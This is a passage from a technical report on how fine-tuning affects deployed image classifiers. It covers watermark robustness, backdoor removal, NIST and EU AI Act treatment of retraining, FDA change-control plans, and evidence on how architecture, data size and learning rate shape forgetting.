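Work on model ownership uses "attack" in yet another sense. Nagai, Uchida and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks*, call fine-tuning the most feasible attack on a watermark, whether or not anyone intends it as one. Fine-tuning is an attack in this sense because it threatens the watermark, even if the person doing it only wants to adapt the model to a new task.

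Their watermark is a string of bits hidden in one convolutional layer. They average the layer's filters to get a list of weights w, then read each bit j with a secret table of numbers X:

bⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

During training, an extra term in the loss pushes each sum to the correct side of zero. In one simple version, a bit depends on the difference between two weights. If the weights are 0.30 and 0.10, the difference is 0.20 and the bit is 1. If fine-tuning moves them to 0.27 and 0.13, the difference shrinks to 0.14 but the bit is still 1. Nagai and colleagues found that their watermark survived fine-tuning and remained complete after they pruned 65% of the weights.

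Someone who wants to remove an ownership mark can still try fine-tuning the model for longer or at a higher learning rate. Designers of these marks now treat resistance to fine-tuning as a basic requirement.

Fine-tuning can also embed watermarks. Nagai and colleagues suggest that an owner could fine-tune a separate watermark into each customer's copy, so that the owner can trace a leaked copy to the customer. They also describe a platform that embeds watermarks on the copyright holder's behalf. The platform changes weights it doesn't own, but it has permission, so this isn't tampering under the authority test. Le Merrer and Trédan count watermarking among their five attacks because somebody else could do the same to a deployed model without permission.

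Defenders also use fine-tuning to repair models. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists it with pruning and retraining as ways to clean a classifier after someone has found a backdoor in it. Continued training can also remove a backdoor unintentionally. In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by sending in updates, most backdoors fade once the compromised devices stop taking part regularly. But attackers have designed some backdoors to survive fine-tuning of a network's last few layers on clean data, and others last longer because they sit in weights that the network hardly uses.

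Fine-tuning a model to remove a backdoor can also remove the owner's watermark. In the watermark that Le Merrer and Trédan tested, the owner fine-tunes the model to give particular labels to particular, slightly altered images. This is technically close to a backdoor, so the same fine-tuning could weaken both. A host that removes a backdoor without telling the owner may therefore erase the watermark, along with the evidence of the original attack. Reporting the backdoor and asking for permission first would avoid this.

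### NIST's taxonomy and draft controls

In Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, hostile fine-tuning belongs under model poisoning, which they define as an attempt to directly modify a trained model to give it malicious functionality. In one of their examples, the attacker derives a trigger from a trained network, then retrains the network to respond to it.

The definition combines intent with effect. It treats an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system fail its intended objectives and produce the predictions the attacker wants. Retraining a classifier to misread stop signs fits this exactly. Poisoning that lowers accuracy broadly counts as an availability attack, because users can no longer get reliable service. Neither a host's well-meant retraining nor secret compression to save money fits either category, and an intruder who only raised accuracy would be hard to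 place. The definition is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but an owner who used it to define tampering would miss three of the four cases in the table, all except the authorised update.

Retraining a deployed classifier also fits the taxonomy a little awkwardly. Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning in the training stage, and the main attacks they list for the deployment stage leave the weights alone. An intruder who takes a model out of service, trains it further and puts it back moves it between the two stages. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI to traditional cybersecurity, so breaking into the model's storage is outside their scope even if the retraining is inside it. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance and sets no legal standard.

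NIST (2026) covers authorised retraining in a draft outline of security controls for using and fine-tuning predictive AI. The outline treats maintenance as a normal stage in a model's life. In one of its two scenarios, an employer uses a model to screen job applicants and updates it after successful and unsuccessful interviews and hires. The draft applies the authority test by limiting every person, service and training pipeline to the access rights it needs. Pipelines may have their own identities so that a log shows which one acted. The organisation using the model also analyses the impact of each change, since even a minor configuration change could significantly alter the model's behaviour.

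These controls are some way from final. The project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the January outline in October 2026. (An executive order in September had told federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".)

### Substantial modification in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, regulates changes to high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops or commissions a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Before putting it on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

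A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Motive is irrelevant, and there is no minimum number of training examples. Fine-tuning on 300 images could qualify, while a much larger run might not if the provider had planned it.

Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, whether the provider or someone else makes it. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment.

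The European Commission's *Article 25*, a web page with the text as of 27 July 2026, covers changes made by distributors, importers, deployers (the organisations that use a system) and other third parties. Any of them becomes the provider of a high-risk system by rebranding or substantially modifying it, or by changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but generally has to cooperate with the new provider.

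Suppose an employer buys a classifier for screening applicants and fine-tunes it on 300 of its own past hires. If the seller planned for such retraining and had it assessed, the employer can probably remain a deployer. If the seller didn't, and the retrained model no longer meets, say, the accuracy requirements, the employer takes on the provider's duties, including a new assessment. The seller's permission alone wouldn't change this. A host that secretly compressed the model without affecting its compliance or purpose would have tampered with it, but would not have made a substantial modification.

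Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, so the test is whether the person making the change was authorised. The article also mentions model poisoning, but only in the sense of manipulated pre-trained components used in training, which is narrower than Vassilev and colleagues' definition.

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), and to systems built into other regulated products in 2028. It is also not settled how much retraining counts as substantial. The EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on this in June 2026, according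 to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

### Retraining approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed system for authorising retraining. A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device must normally make a new FDA submission before selling the changed version, which is a slow way to maintain a classifier. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

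FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 recommends that a plan for an AI-enabled device have three parts. The first describes the intended modifications. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining and testing the model, and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The changes have to stay within the device's intended use. A plan for a classifier that flags suspicious spots on chest scans might allow retraining on images from new scanner models, provided that the new version misses no more tumours than the old one on a separate test set.

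A plan like this authorises a procedure, and even the model's creator can depart from it. If the manufacturer used cheaper, less reliable labels than the protocol specified, the FDA's advance approval would not cover the new version. The change would still not count as tampering under Le Merrer and Trédan's definition, because the model's creator made it.

Owners could use this idea in their contracts with hosts. A contract could specify the source of the new images, the layers the host may train and the lowest acceptable accuracy on the owner's test set. The host's well-meant retraining would then count as maintenance if it stayed within those limits and as tampering if it didn't. The owner would need a way to check whether the host had kept to them.

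## How much accuracy do different architectures lose?

Le Merrer and Trédan fine-tuned three digit classifiers on 300 images, which lowered their accuracy by between 0.02 and 1.33 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 98.49% to 97.54% for the MLP, from 99.32% to 97.99% for the CNN, and from 99.19% to 99.17% for the recurrent network, which they call an IRNN. The table converts these figures to mistakes per 10,000 test images and adds the other modifications they tried on the same networks.

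| | MLP | CNN | IRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 151 | 68 | 81 |
| Fine-tuning on 300 images | 246 | 201 | 83 |
| Watermarking | 252 | 114 | 85 |
| Quantization | 149 | 72 | 84 |
| Flooring (small weights set to zero) | 251 | 171 | 179 |

Fine-tuning nearly tripled the CNN's mistakes and raised the MLP's by 63%, while the IRNN made two more than before.

Quantization hardly affected accuracy because rounding errors mostly cancel, although it can move the weights further than a short fine-tuning run. Le Merrer and Trédan kept their software's default settings, which allow 8-bit values between −6 and 6. Neighbouring values are 0.047 apart, so rounding moves a weight by up to 0.024, compared with about 0.017 for the ten RMSprop updates described earlier.

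The flooring row can't be used to compare architectures, because Le Merrer and Trédan chose each network's threshold to lower its accuracy by about one percentage point. The thresholds were 0.073 for the MLP, 0.051 for the CNN and 0.341 for the IRNN.

The watermarking row is more useful because the owner inserts this watermark by fine-tuning. The MLP made 101 more mistakes, about as many as after the 300-image run. The CNN made only 46 more, although it lost more accuracy than the MLP in the other retraining test. The IRNN barely changed in either test. Its stability is the only pattern in the table that needs explaining.

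### One run per network

The drops for the MLP and the CNN are too large to be due to chance in which test images MNIST contains. Fine-tuning changed the outcome for at most 269 of the CNN's test images, which would happen if it corrected all 68 original mistakes and introduced 201 new ones. The standard deviation of the net change would then be about √269, or 16 images, and the CNN classified 133 fewer images correctly. The same calculation for the MLP gives 20 images, against a loss of 95. The two losses differ by only 38 images, which could be chance.

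Variation between runs is a bigger unknown. A different random 300 images, or a second MLP trained from a different random start, might have given quite different accuracy losses. Le Merrer and Trédan repeated their detection experiments ten times but report a single accuracy for each network and modification, with no spread.

They also don't mention removing the 300 images from the test set before measuring accuracy again. Leaving them in would slightly inflate the fine-tuned networks' accuracy. Suppose the MLP classified all 300 correctly after fine-tuning. Its 246 mistakes would then all be among the other 9,700 images, an error rate of 2.54%, and its loss would be 1.03 percentage points instead of 0.95. The same adjustment raises the CNN's loss from 1.33 to 1.39 points and the IRNN's from 0.02 to about 0.05, so the IRNN still loses much less accuracy than the other two.

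### Which networks were they?

A more serious problem is that the learning rate, optimiser and number of epochs for the fine-tuning are unknown. Le Merrer and Trédan name the three Keras example scripts that their networks came from, and those scripts include settings for the original training. But adding up the weights in each script's layers gives the paper's total only for the MLP.

| Network | Weights in the paper | Weights in the named script | Optimiser and learning rate in the named script |
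|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 669,706 | 669,706 | RMSprop, 0.001 |
| CNN | 710,218 | 1,199,882 | Adadelta, 1.0 |
| IRNN | 199,434 | 11,210 | RMSprop, 0.000001 |

Debian's copy of the MLP script and Keras' *mnist_cnn.py* both use their optimiser's default learning rate. Keras' *Usage of optimizers* lists the defaults as 0.001 for RMSprop and 1.0 for Adadelta. The two rates aren't comparable, because Adadelta also scales each step by the size of its earlier steps.

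The CNN may instead have come from CleverHans, a library for attacking classifiers with altered images, which Le Merrer and Trédan used. This is a guess based on a matching weight count, since the small CNN in CleverHans' *mnist_tutorial_tf.py* also has exactly 710,218 weights. The tutorial trains it at a learning rate of 0.001 on softened labels, which set the target probability for the correct class to 0.9 instead of 1. If Le Merrer and Trédan trained the CNN this way and then fine-tuned it on ordinary labels, even a correctly classified image would have produced an error of about 0.1. That is roughly 20 times the error assumed earlier for the MLP's correct predictions, and it could have made the CNN lose more accuracy for reasons unrelated to convolution.

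The IRNN's stability is the most puzzling result. Keras' *mnist_irnn.md*, the script that Le Merrer and Trédan name, sets a learning rate of 0.000001, a thousandth of the MLP's. If they kept that rate for the fine-tuning, ten updates would have moved each weight by about 0.00002. Few trained networks would lose accuracy from so small a change, so the low learning rate could explain the IRNN's stability just as well as its recurrence could.

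There are good reasons to doubt this, though. The script's description gives an accuracy of 0.93 after 900 epochs, while Le Merrer and Trédan report 0.9918 after 900. Even the paper that introduced the IRNN reports only 97% accuracy on the test digits. The weight count is also off by a factor of almost 18.

Another Keras example, *mnist_hierarchical_rnn.py*, has exactly 199,434 weights. It uses two LSTM layers, which have gates that control how much of the internal state carries over from one step to the next. The first layer turns each row of 28 pixels into a list of 128 numbers, and the second reads the 28 lists in order. The script reaches an accuracy of 0.9864 after five epochs, so 0.9918 is plausible with longer training. Like the MLP script, it uses RMSprop's default learning rate. If Le Merrer and Trédan used this network and kept its settings, the tiny-step explanation is wrong, and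 something about the LSTM layers may have protected the network.

An exact match of a six-digit number is strong evidence that the "IRNN" was really this LSTM network. But the 900 epochs clearly come from the IRNN script, so the published details point to two different networks. Neither script shows how Le Merrer and Trédan fine-tuned their network.

### Signs of robustness that don't depend on the learning rate

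Le Merrer and Trédan also tested the networks without further training, by adding random noise to every weight and looking for test images whose labels changed. Noise of up to ±0.07 was enough to find just over 100 such images for the MLP and the CNN, but the recurrent network needed ±0.245. They suggest that recurrence may make a network more robust to direct changes to its weights, and they cite the 900 epochs of training as a sign of the recurrent network's stability. The long training is weak evidence for this, since a very small learning rate would also make training slow.

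The noise test is better evidence, but its results depend on the scale of the weights. Adding 0.245 to a weight of 2 changes it by about 12%, while adding 0.07 to a weight of 0.05 more than doubles it. The recurrent network's high flooring threshold suggests that many of its weights are larger than the MLP's, so it may seem more robust partly because the same noise is smaller relative to its weights. A network could also tolerate a lot of random noise and still be sensitive to the coordinated changes of fine-tuning.

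Distance from the decision boundary doesn't predict accuracy loss either. Le Merrer and Trédan also changed the pixels of test images in the direction that most increases the model's loss function, until at least 200 of the 10,000 images got a new label. This took a change of 0.04 per pixel for the MLP, 0.08 for the CNN and 0.14 for the recurrent network, on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, the CNN's images were further from its boundaries than the MLP's, yet the CNN lost more accuracy when fine-tuned.

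### Larger image classifiers

Le Merrer and Trédan also tested five much larger networks (VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121), but only with flooring, so their results don't show how these networks respond to fine-tuning. They also couldn't measure accuracy losses, because the test photographs showed people who weren't among the labels the networks had learned. They could only record whether a label changed. DenseNet121 was sensitive enough to need its own range of thresholds. Its size doesn't explain this, since it has 8.1 million weights, about twice as many as MobileNet and far fewer than VGG16.

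In *DeepiSign*, a paper on hiding a fragile watermark in a CNN's weights, Abuadbba, Kim and Nepal (2021) found that fine-tuning raised accuracy slightly. They tested ResNet18, VGG16, AlexNet and MobileNet, using MNIST and two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They don't say how large the increase was or whether it was the same for every network.

Unlike the 300-image test, Abuadbba and colleagues changed only the learning rate, from 0.0001 to 0.001, and they don't mention a small sample of new data. If they kept training on the original images, the networks were unlikely to forget them. The networks also had more room to improve, since ResNet18 started at 88.40% on CIFAR-10 and 67.71% on ImageNet. The higher learning rate may have continued training that had stopped too early. The result is therefore not evidence that these four architectures would lose less accuracy than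 a small CNN when fine-tuned on 300 new images.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Most of the recent evidence comes from continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks one after another. Researchers typically divide an image collection by class, train the network on a few classes at a time, and measure how far accuracy on the earlier classes falls. Losses of 30 or 40 percentage points are normal, much larger than those from fine-tuning on a random sample of the same ten digits. The sizes of the losses therefore don't apply to the 300-image case, though the comparisons between architectures may.

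*PatchAdaNet* (2026) compares a CNN and a vision transformer within the same continual-learning method. After each task, it records the largest drop in accuracy on any earlier task. On CIFAR-10, split into five tasks, the CNN's largest drop was about 81 points after the second task and the transformer's was about 24. By the fourth task the transformer's had risen to 58, nearly the same as the CNN's. After the last task, the CNN's was about 46 and the transformer's about 19. On CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks, the CNN's fluctuated between 30 and 60 points and the transformer's mostly between 20 and 45. On miniImageNet, both stayed between 20 and 55, and neither model had a lasting advantage.

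The transformer forgot less on two collections and about the same on the third. The size of its lead on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on when it was measured, with almost no difference in the measurement taken after the fourth task. The method also keeps parts of the network frozen during the new training, so the result may not hold when fine-tuning can change every weight.

Architecture also affects which images a network gets wrong. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, fine-tuned a CNN (ResNet-18) and a small vision transformer (DeiT-Small) on the same retinal scans and, separately, on photographs of 200 bird species. After every epoch, they counted a training image as forgotten if the network had classified it correctly one epoch earlier and now got it wrong. They then ranked the images by their rate of forgetting and compared the rankings between runs, using a correlation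 in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

On the retinal scans, two runs of the same architecture agreed with a correlation of 0.45 or 0.59, depending on the architecture, while a CNN run and a transformer run agreed with a correlation of only 0.30. The ordering was the same on the bird photographs. Daga and Ramu used ten random seeds and a fixed division into training and test images, which makes this comparison better controlled than most. They trained on one dataset throughout and never measured the loss of an earlier skill, and they distinguish the forgetting they studied from the continual-learning kind. Their finding suggests that fine-tuning on the same 300 images could damage a CNN and a transformer in different places, even if both lost the same amount of accuracy.

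### Width and depth

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether bigger networks forget less. That year, Ramasesh and colleagues found that size helped only in networks pretrained on a large, general dataset. Mirzadeh and colleagues, whose papers include *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning*, found that adding width (more units per layer) reduced forgetting even in networks trained from scratch, but adding depth did not. In 2023, Wenger and colleagues found that the benefit of width disappeared with longer training.

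*The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) offers a likely way to reconcile these results by distinguishing two ways a network can learn. In "lazy" training, the outputs of the hidden units barely change, and the network learns mostly by recombining features it already has. The kernel described earlier stays nearly constant. In "rich" training, the hidden layers learn new features, which can overwrite old ones.

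Under the usual way of setting up a network, making it wider also makes it lazier. Graldi and colleagues divide the network's output by a factor γ, which in their alternative set-up grows with the width N:

γ = γ₀√N.

γ₀ controls how rich the training is, from 0 (fully lazy) to 1 (rich). It is scaled so that both set-ups agree at a width of 64. The usual set-up keeps γ at 1 whatever the width, so its effective γ₀ at width N is √(64/N), which is 0.5 when N = 256. Widening the network in the usual set-up therefore also makes its training lazier.

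Graldi and colleagues separated the effect of width from that of feature learning by training ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10, split into a sequence of tasks. With the usual set-up, wider networks forgot less. But when they fixed γ₀, which controls the amount of feature learning, at 1, extra width didn't reduce forgetting. The best γ₀ was about 0.1 at every width, and forgetting rose sharply above it. This also explains Wenger's result, since longer training moves the network further from its starting point and out of the lazy regime, where features barely change. Removing the ResNet's skip connections, which let signals bypass a layer, made no significant difference to forgetting.

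Graldi and colleagues measure forgetting as the relative drop in accuracy, so a network doesn't look stable merely because it never learned much. If one network falls from 90% to 45% and another from 60% to 30%, the first loses 45 points and the second 30, but both lose half their accuracy.

Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective* that depth matters when the total number of weights stays the same. They built wide, shallow networks and deep, narrow ones with nearly equal weight counts, and trained them on sequences of tasks. The table gives each network's average accuracy on new tasks and how many points it had lost on earlier tasks by the end of the sequence.

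| Network | Depth | Width | New-task accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 11 million weights | 10 | 96 | 83.4 | 33.2 |
| | 18 | 64 | 86.4 | 35.8 |
| | 26 | 52 | 86.7 | 36.0 |
| MLP, 1.9 million weights | 3 | 1,050 | 79.2 | 26.8 |
| | 4 | 800 | 84.2 | 42.1 |
| | 5 | 680 | 87.4 | 59.3 |
| Vision transformer, 3.8 million weights | 5 | 49 | 79.0 | 39.5 |
| | 11 | 32 | 79.5 | 40.5 |

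The wide, shallow version forgot least in all three families but also learned the new tasks least well. In the MLPs, which learned MNIST digits in five tasks, two extra layers more than doubled the forgetting and raised accuracy on new tasks by only eight points. The ResNet differences are only slightly larger than the variation between runs with different task orders, and the transformer figures include no measure of spread.

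Lu and colleagues didn't design the table to compare architecture families. The ResNets and transformers learned the same 100 classes of photographs, but the transformers had a third as many weights and used a different optimiser and learning rate. All the networks were also trained with safeguards against forgetting that an attacker might not use. The ResNets and transformers could replay 2,000 stored images from earlier tasks, and the MLPs used a method that discourages changes to the old outputs.

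*TamperNN*'s MLP has two hidden layers of 512 units and its CNN may have three convolutional layers, so the two networks also differ in depth.

### Does size protect a network?

The evidence on size alone is mixed. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that wider ResNets forget more slowly on CIFAR-100, and that layers nearer the output forget faster and lose more. Forgetting here means loss of information in the hidden layers, and that information can degrade before or after the predictions do. Slower forgetting would matter in a short fine-tuning run, which may end before the damage is complete.

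In small regression experiments, *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) finds that forgetting rises with network size until the network has about as many weights as the task needs, then falls. Two studies that tested different ranges of network size could therefore correctly report opposite effects.

A network's size can also affect whether more new data reduces or increases forgetting. In *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025), a tiny transformer forgot less of its first task as the number of examples in the second task grew. A somewhat larger one also forgot less up to about 250 examples, but more data beyond that increased forgetting. Both were one-layer networks trained on artificial data, so the 250-example threshold can't be used to predict how a digit classifier would respond to 300 images.

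*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found a more regular pattern in robot-control models trained from scratch. The smallest had a forgetting score of 0.11, where zero means no forgetting. Replacing its image-processing part, a ResNet of half a million weights, with an 80-million-weight model of a different design lowered the score to 0.063. A 400-million-weight version of the new design lowered it to 0.026. The first replacement changed both architecture and size, but going from 80 million to 400 million weights changed mainly size, so size probably did help here.

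Studies of language models disagree on whether larger models forget less. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that fine-tuning could erase up to 80% of the progress small models made in their original training, while larger models kept more. But *CapTrack* (2026), which measured many separate abilities, found no consistent relation between size and forgetting. Smaller models did clearly worse on a few abilities, such as citing sources, but for most abilities the new data and the training method mattered more than size.

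Even two networks with the same architecture and size can lose different amounts of accuracy, because their original training left them with different weights. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained identical 60-million-weight language models with either AdamW, a standard optimiser, or SAM, which favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. In the earlier formula, this means a smaller H. After fine-tuning to the same performance on new data, the SAM models had forgotten less. *TamperNN*'s MLP and CNN may well have been trained with different optimisers, and that alone could have made one of them more fragile.

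### An experiment that would isolate architecture

None of these comparisons varies only the architecture and fine-tunes on a few hundred images. A test that did both would need little computing power on MNIST.

The experimenter could build an MLP, a CNN, an LSTM network and a vision transformer in two sizes, say 200,000 and 700,000 weights, and train each from ten random starts. All 80 classifiers would use the same optimiser and stop training at the same error rate on held-out images, because fine-tuning has less to correct in a network that starts with 68 mistakes than in one that starts with 151.

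Half of the 10,000 test images would supply ten separate batches of 300, and the other 5,000 would serve only to measure accuracy. Every classifier would get the same ten batches in the same order, with the optimiser's running averages reset to zero. A good classifier gets very few of 300 random MNIST images wrong, so five of the batches should contain something new for it to learn, such as thicker strokes or a different scanner's contrast.

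The best learning rate depends heavily on the architecture, so the experimenter would need to try several. Testing seven rates, each ten times the last, would take 5,600 short runs. After every update, they would record the loss on the 300 images and the accuracy on the 5,000, then compare architectures at points where they fit the new images equally well. Otherwise, a network that had learned nothing from the batch would look robust.

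The result can also depend on when the networks are compared. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned small networks that draw pictures. The type that was more resistant in the end changed more than the conventionally trained networks in the first few cycles, and the conventional networks took between 14 and 26 cycles to fall behind. A comparison after a single epoch could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which type was more resistant.

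A control run would fine-tune each classifier on 300 of its original training images. Since these images aren't new, any lost accuracy would come from restarting training on a small sample.

The same runs would also test the two explanations for the recurrent network's result in *TamperNN*. If the MLP makes only two or three more mistakes at a learning rate of 0.000001, the small learning rate is enough to explain the result. If the LSTM network keeps its accuracy at 0.001 while fitting the 300 images as well as the MLP does, the architecture explains it.

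## How do the amount of data, the learning rate and the layers trained affect the damage?

Adding images to a fine-tuning run can reduce or increase the damage. If the new images come from the same source as the original training data, the average gradient over n of them typically differs from the true gradient, the average over all such images, by an amount proportional to 1/√n. An estimate from 5,000 images is therefore about seven times as precise as one from 100. The true gradient of a well-trained network is close to zero, so in a small run much of the weight change comes from sampling error, which more images reduce. But if the number of epochs stays the same, more images also mean more updates. With batches of 128, an epoch takes one update on 100 images and 40 on 5,000.

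### From 100 to 5,000 images

AprilPyone and Kiya (2021), in *Piracy-Resistant DNN Watermarking by Block-Wise Image Transformation with Secret Key*, fine-tuned ResNet-18 classifiers on 100, 500 and 5,000 images. The classifiers had been trained on CIFAR-10, and each had an ownership watermark based on a secret key. The key is a string of zeros and ones that determines which colour values to invert in each small block of an image. For example, inverting a value of 30 out of 255 gives 225. The owner trains the network to give an image the same label with and without the inversion. A network that does this for the owner's key, but not for other keys, probably came from the owner.

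In the experiment, an attacker tries to add a second watermark. The attacker picks a new key and fine-tunes the network for 30 epochs on a small part of the original training data, using both the plain images and copies inverted with the new key. The table gives accuracy on plain test images for two networks, one with blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and one with blocks of 4 by 4. "Match" is the share of test images that keep their label when inverted with the new key.

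| Images | 2 × 2 blocks: accuracy (%) | Match (%) | 4 × 4 blocks: accuracy (%) | Match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92.74 | | 92.99 | |
| 100 | 89.44 | 13.26 | 91.79 | 16.50 |
| 500 | 83.59 | 31.93 | 87.50 | 23.14 |
| 5,000 | 86.37 | 84.26 | 82.62 | 69.15 |

With 4 by 4 blocks, the loss grew with the number of images, from 1.2 points to 5.5 and then 10.4. With 2 by 2 blocks, it peaked at 9.2 points with 500 images and fell to 6.4 with 5,000. The 5,000 plain images may represent the original task well enough to repair some of the damage, but the network with 4 by 4 blocks showed no such recovery. AprilPyone and Kiya report one result per setting, so the difference between the two networks could also be due to variation between runs.

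Before fine-tuning, a wrong key matched on about 10% of images with the smaller blocks and 16% with the larger ones, so the networks learned almost nothing about the new key from 100 images. That may be why they lost little accuracy, so the small losses don't show that small samples are safe.

The number of updates also increased with the sample size, and half of the training images had inverted colours, which the network had never been trained on. AprilPyone and Kiya didn't test fine-tuning on the plain images alone, so their results don't separate the effect of the sample from the effect of the new key. They also reused the settings of the original 200-epoch training, including a learning rate that peaked at 0.2, which is very high for an already trained network.

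### Learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1

In *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023) used much gentler settings to test whether their detection method could catch small changes. They fine-tuned four classifiers on ordinary training images, at learning rates of 0.001 and below. After each round, they counted how many of the 10,000 test images had changed predicted label. The table gives the average share that changed, called the flip rate.

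| Dataset and network | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.0001 | Rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 2.05% | 1.40% | 1.21% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 6.13% | 5.61% | 4.91% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG19 | 3.83% | 3.10% | 2.90% |

Fine-tuning changed the classifier's label for six images in 10,000 on MNIST and for about 500 to 600 on CIFAR-100, even though the CIFAR-100 fine-tuning was mild and the images weren't adversarial.

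Lowering the learning rate 100-fold cut the flip rate by 41% at most, a surprisingly small drop if the weight updates caused the flips. Batch normalisation may be the reason. Networks of these types use it to rescale the signals between layers, and during training it normally keeps running averages of each signal's mean and spread. Those averages shift with every batch, whatever the learning rate, so some images near a decision boundary could flip even if the weights hardly moved. Yin and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but repeating their runs with a learning rate of zero would show whether it is right.

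The effect is much clearer at higher learning rates. In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, Yao, Song and Jin (2025) took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it on CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs while overwriting its watermark. It reached 71.04% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at a learning rate of 0.005, 69.14% at 0.01 and only 51.88% at 0.1. These figures measure how well the network learned its new task, so even the person doing the fine-tuning was worse off at 0.1. AprilPyone and Kiya's peak rate was twice that. They varied the rate during the run, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable, but the learning rate could account for much of the accuracy their networks lost.

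### The same rate with a different optimiser

The effect of a learning rate depends on the optimiser. The arithmetic for RMSprop and Adam suggested that their first steps would be too large for a model that already fits its data well, and a recent experiment on few-sample fine-tuning found this too. In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) updated all the weights of CLIP, a large model that classifies an image by comparing it with short written descriptions of the classes. They used one to 16 labelled images per class and a learning rate of 0.0001 for both Adam and plain gradient descent.

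Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as large as that of plain gradient descent, depending on the dataset. Accuracy averaged over six datasets was 14.51% after fine-tuning with Adam and 74.93% with plain gradient descent. Adam often left CLIP far less accurate than it had been before fine-tuning.

Mrabah and colleagues then lowered Adam's learning rate once, at the start, so that its first step matched the other optimiser's. Mean accuracy with Adam rose to 76.03%. A warm-up or simply a lower rate also worked. This is good evidence that the learning rate caused the collapse, because the data and the number of trained weights stayed the same. Many researchers had blamed the collapse on updating every weight with so few images, and had trained small add-on modules instead.

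The amount of data still matters. With only a few images, Adam's running average of squared gradients was smaller than it would have been with the full training set, so Adam divided its steps by too little. At the start of training, this alone made the steps about three times too large. A learning rate that is safe for 50,000 images can therefore be too high for 50.

### Longer runs and harder tests

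Whether a longer run does more damage depends on the training data. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned for 100 rounds at a learning rate of 0.001 and followed 100 ordinary images. Almost none changed label, and the number that did hardly grew over the run.

Long training runs on very few images are riskier. *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Mrabah, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) trained CLIP on one image per class for 300 epochs and measured how far test accuracy fell from its peak. The average drop over 11 datasets was 7.97 points for LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The drop was 0.93 points for the paper's own method, which picks a small set of weights at the start and moves each by exactly 0.00001 per update. This fixed step limits how far any weight can move, however confident the model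 becomes about its few examples.

Tests with weak fine-tuning settings have already misled researchers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) studied 11 watermarks that teach a classifier to give chosen labels to a secret set of images. The original papers had tested eight of the 11 against fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues still erased many of them by fine-tuning, and concluded that the earlier tests had been too weak.

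Their own runs lasted ten epochs and used half of each dataset's test images. To protect accuracy, they added images from a different dataset, which the model itself labelled. After exploratory runs, they chose learning rates from 0.0001 for TinyImageNet to 0.01 for MNIST. After fine-tuning, 19 of 55 watermarked classifiers gave the chosen label to fewer than 10% of the secret images while losing no more than five points of test accuracy. Raising the 10% threshold to 80% increased the number to 36.

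Lee and colleagues were trying to destroy watermarks, so their results don't measure ordinary damage. Still, a classifier that keeps its accuracy through one mild run might lose it over ten epochs at a higher learning rate. They also noticed that accuracy tended to fall more when a dataset had many classes. Yin and colleagues' flip rates are consistent with this. The same type of network changed its predictions three to four times as often on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. With more classes, there are more decision boundaries that an image could be close to.

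### Training only the last layer

Someone who fine-tunes a classifier can freeze some of its layers and train the rest. Training only the last layer of Le Merrer and Trédan's MLP would adjust 5,130 of its 669,706 weights, and the hidden layers would still compute the same features.

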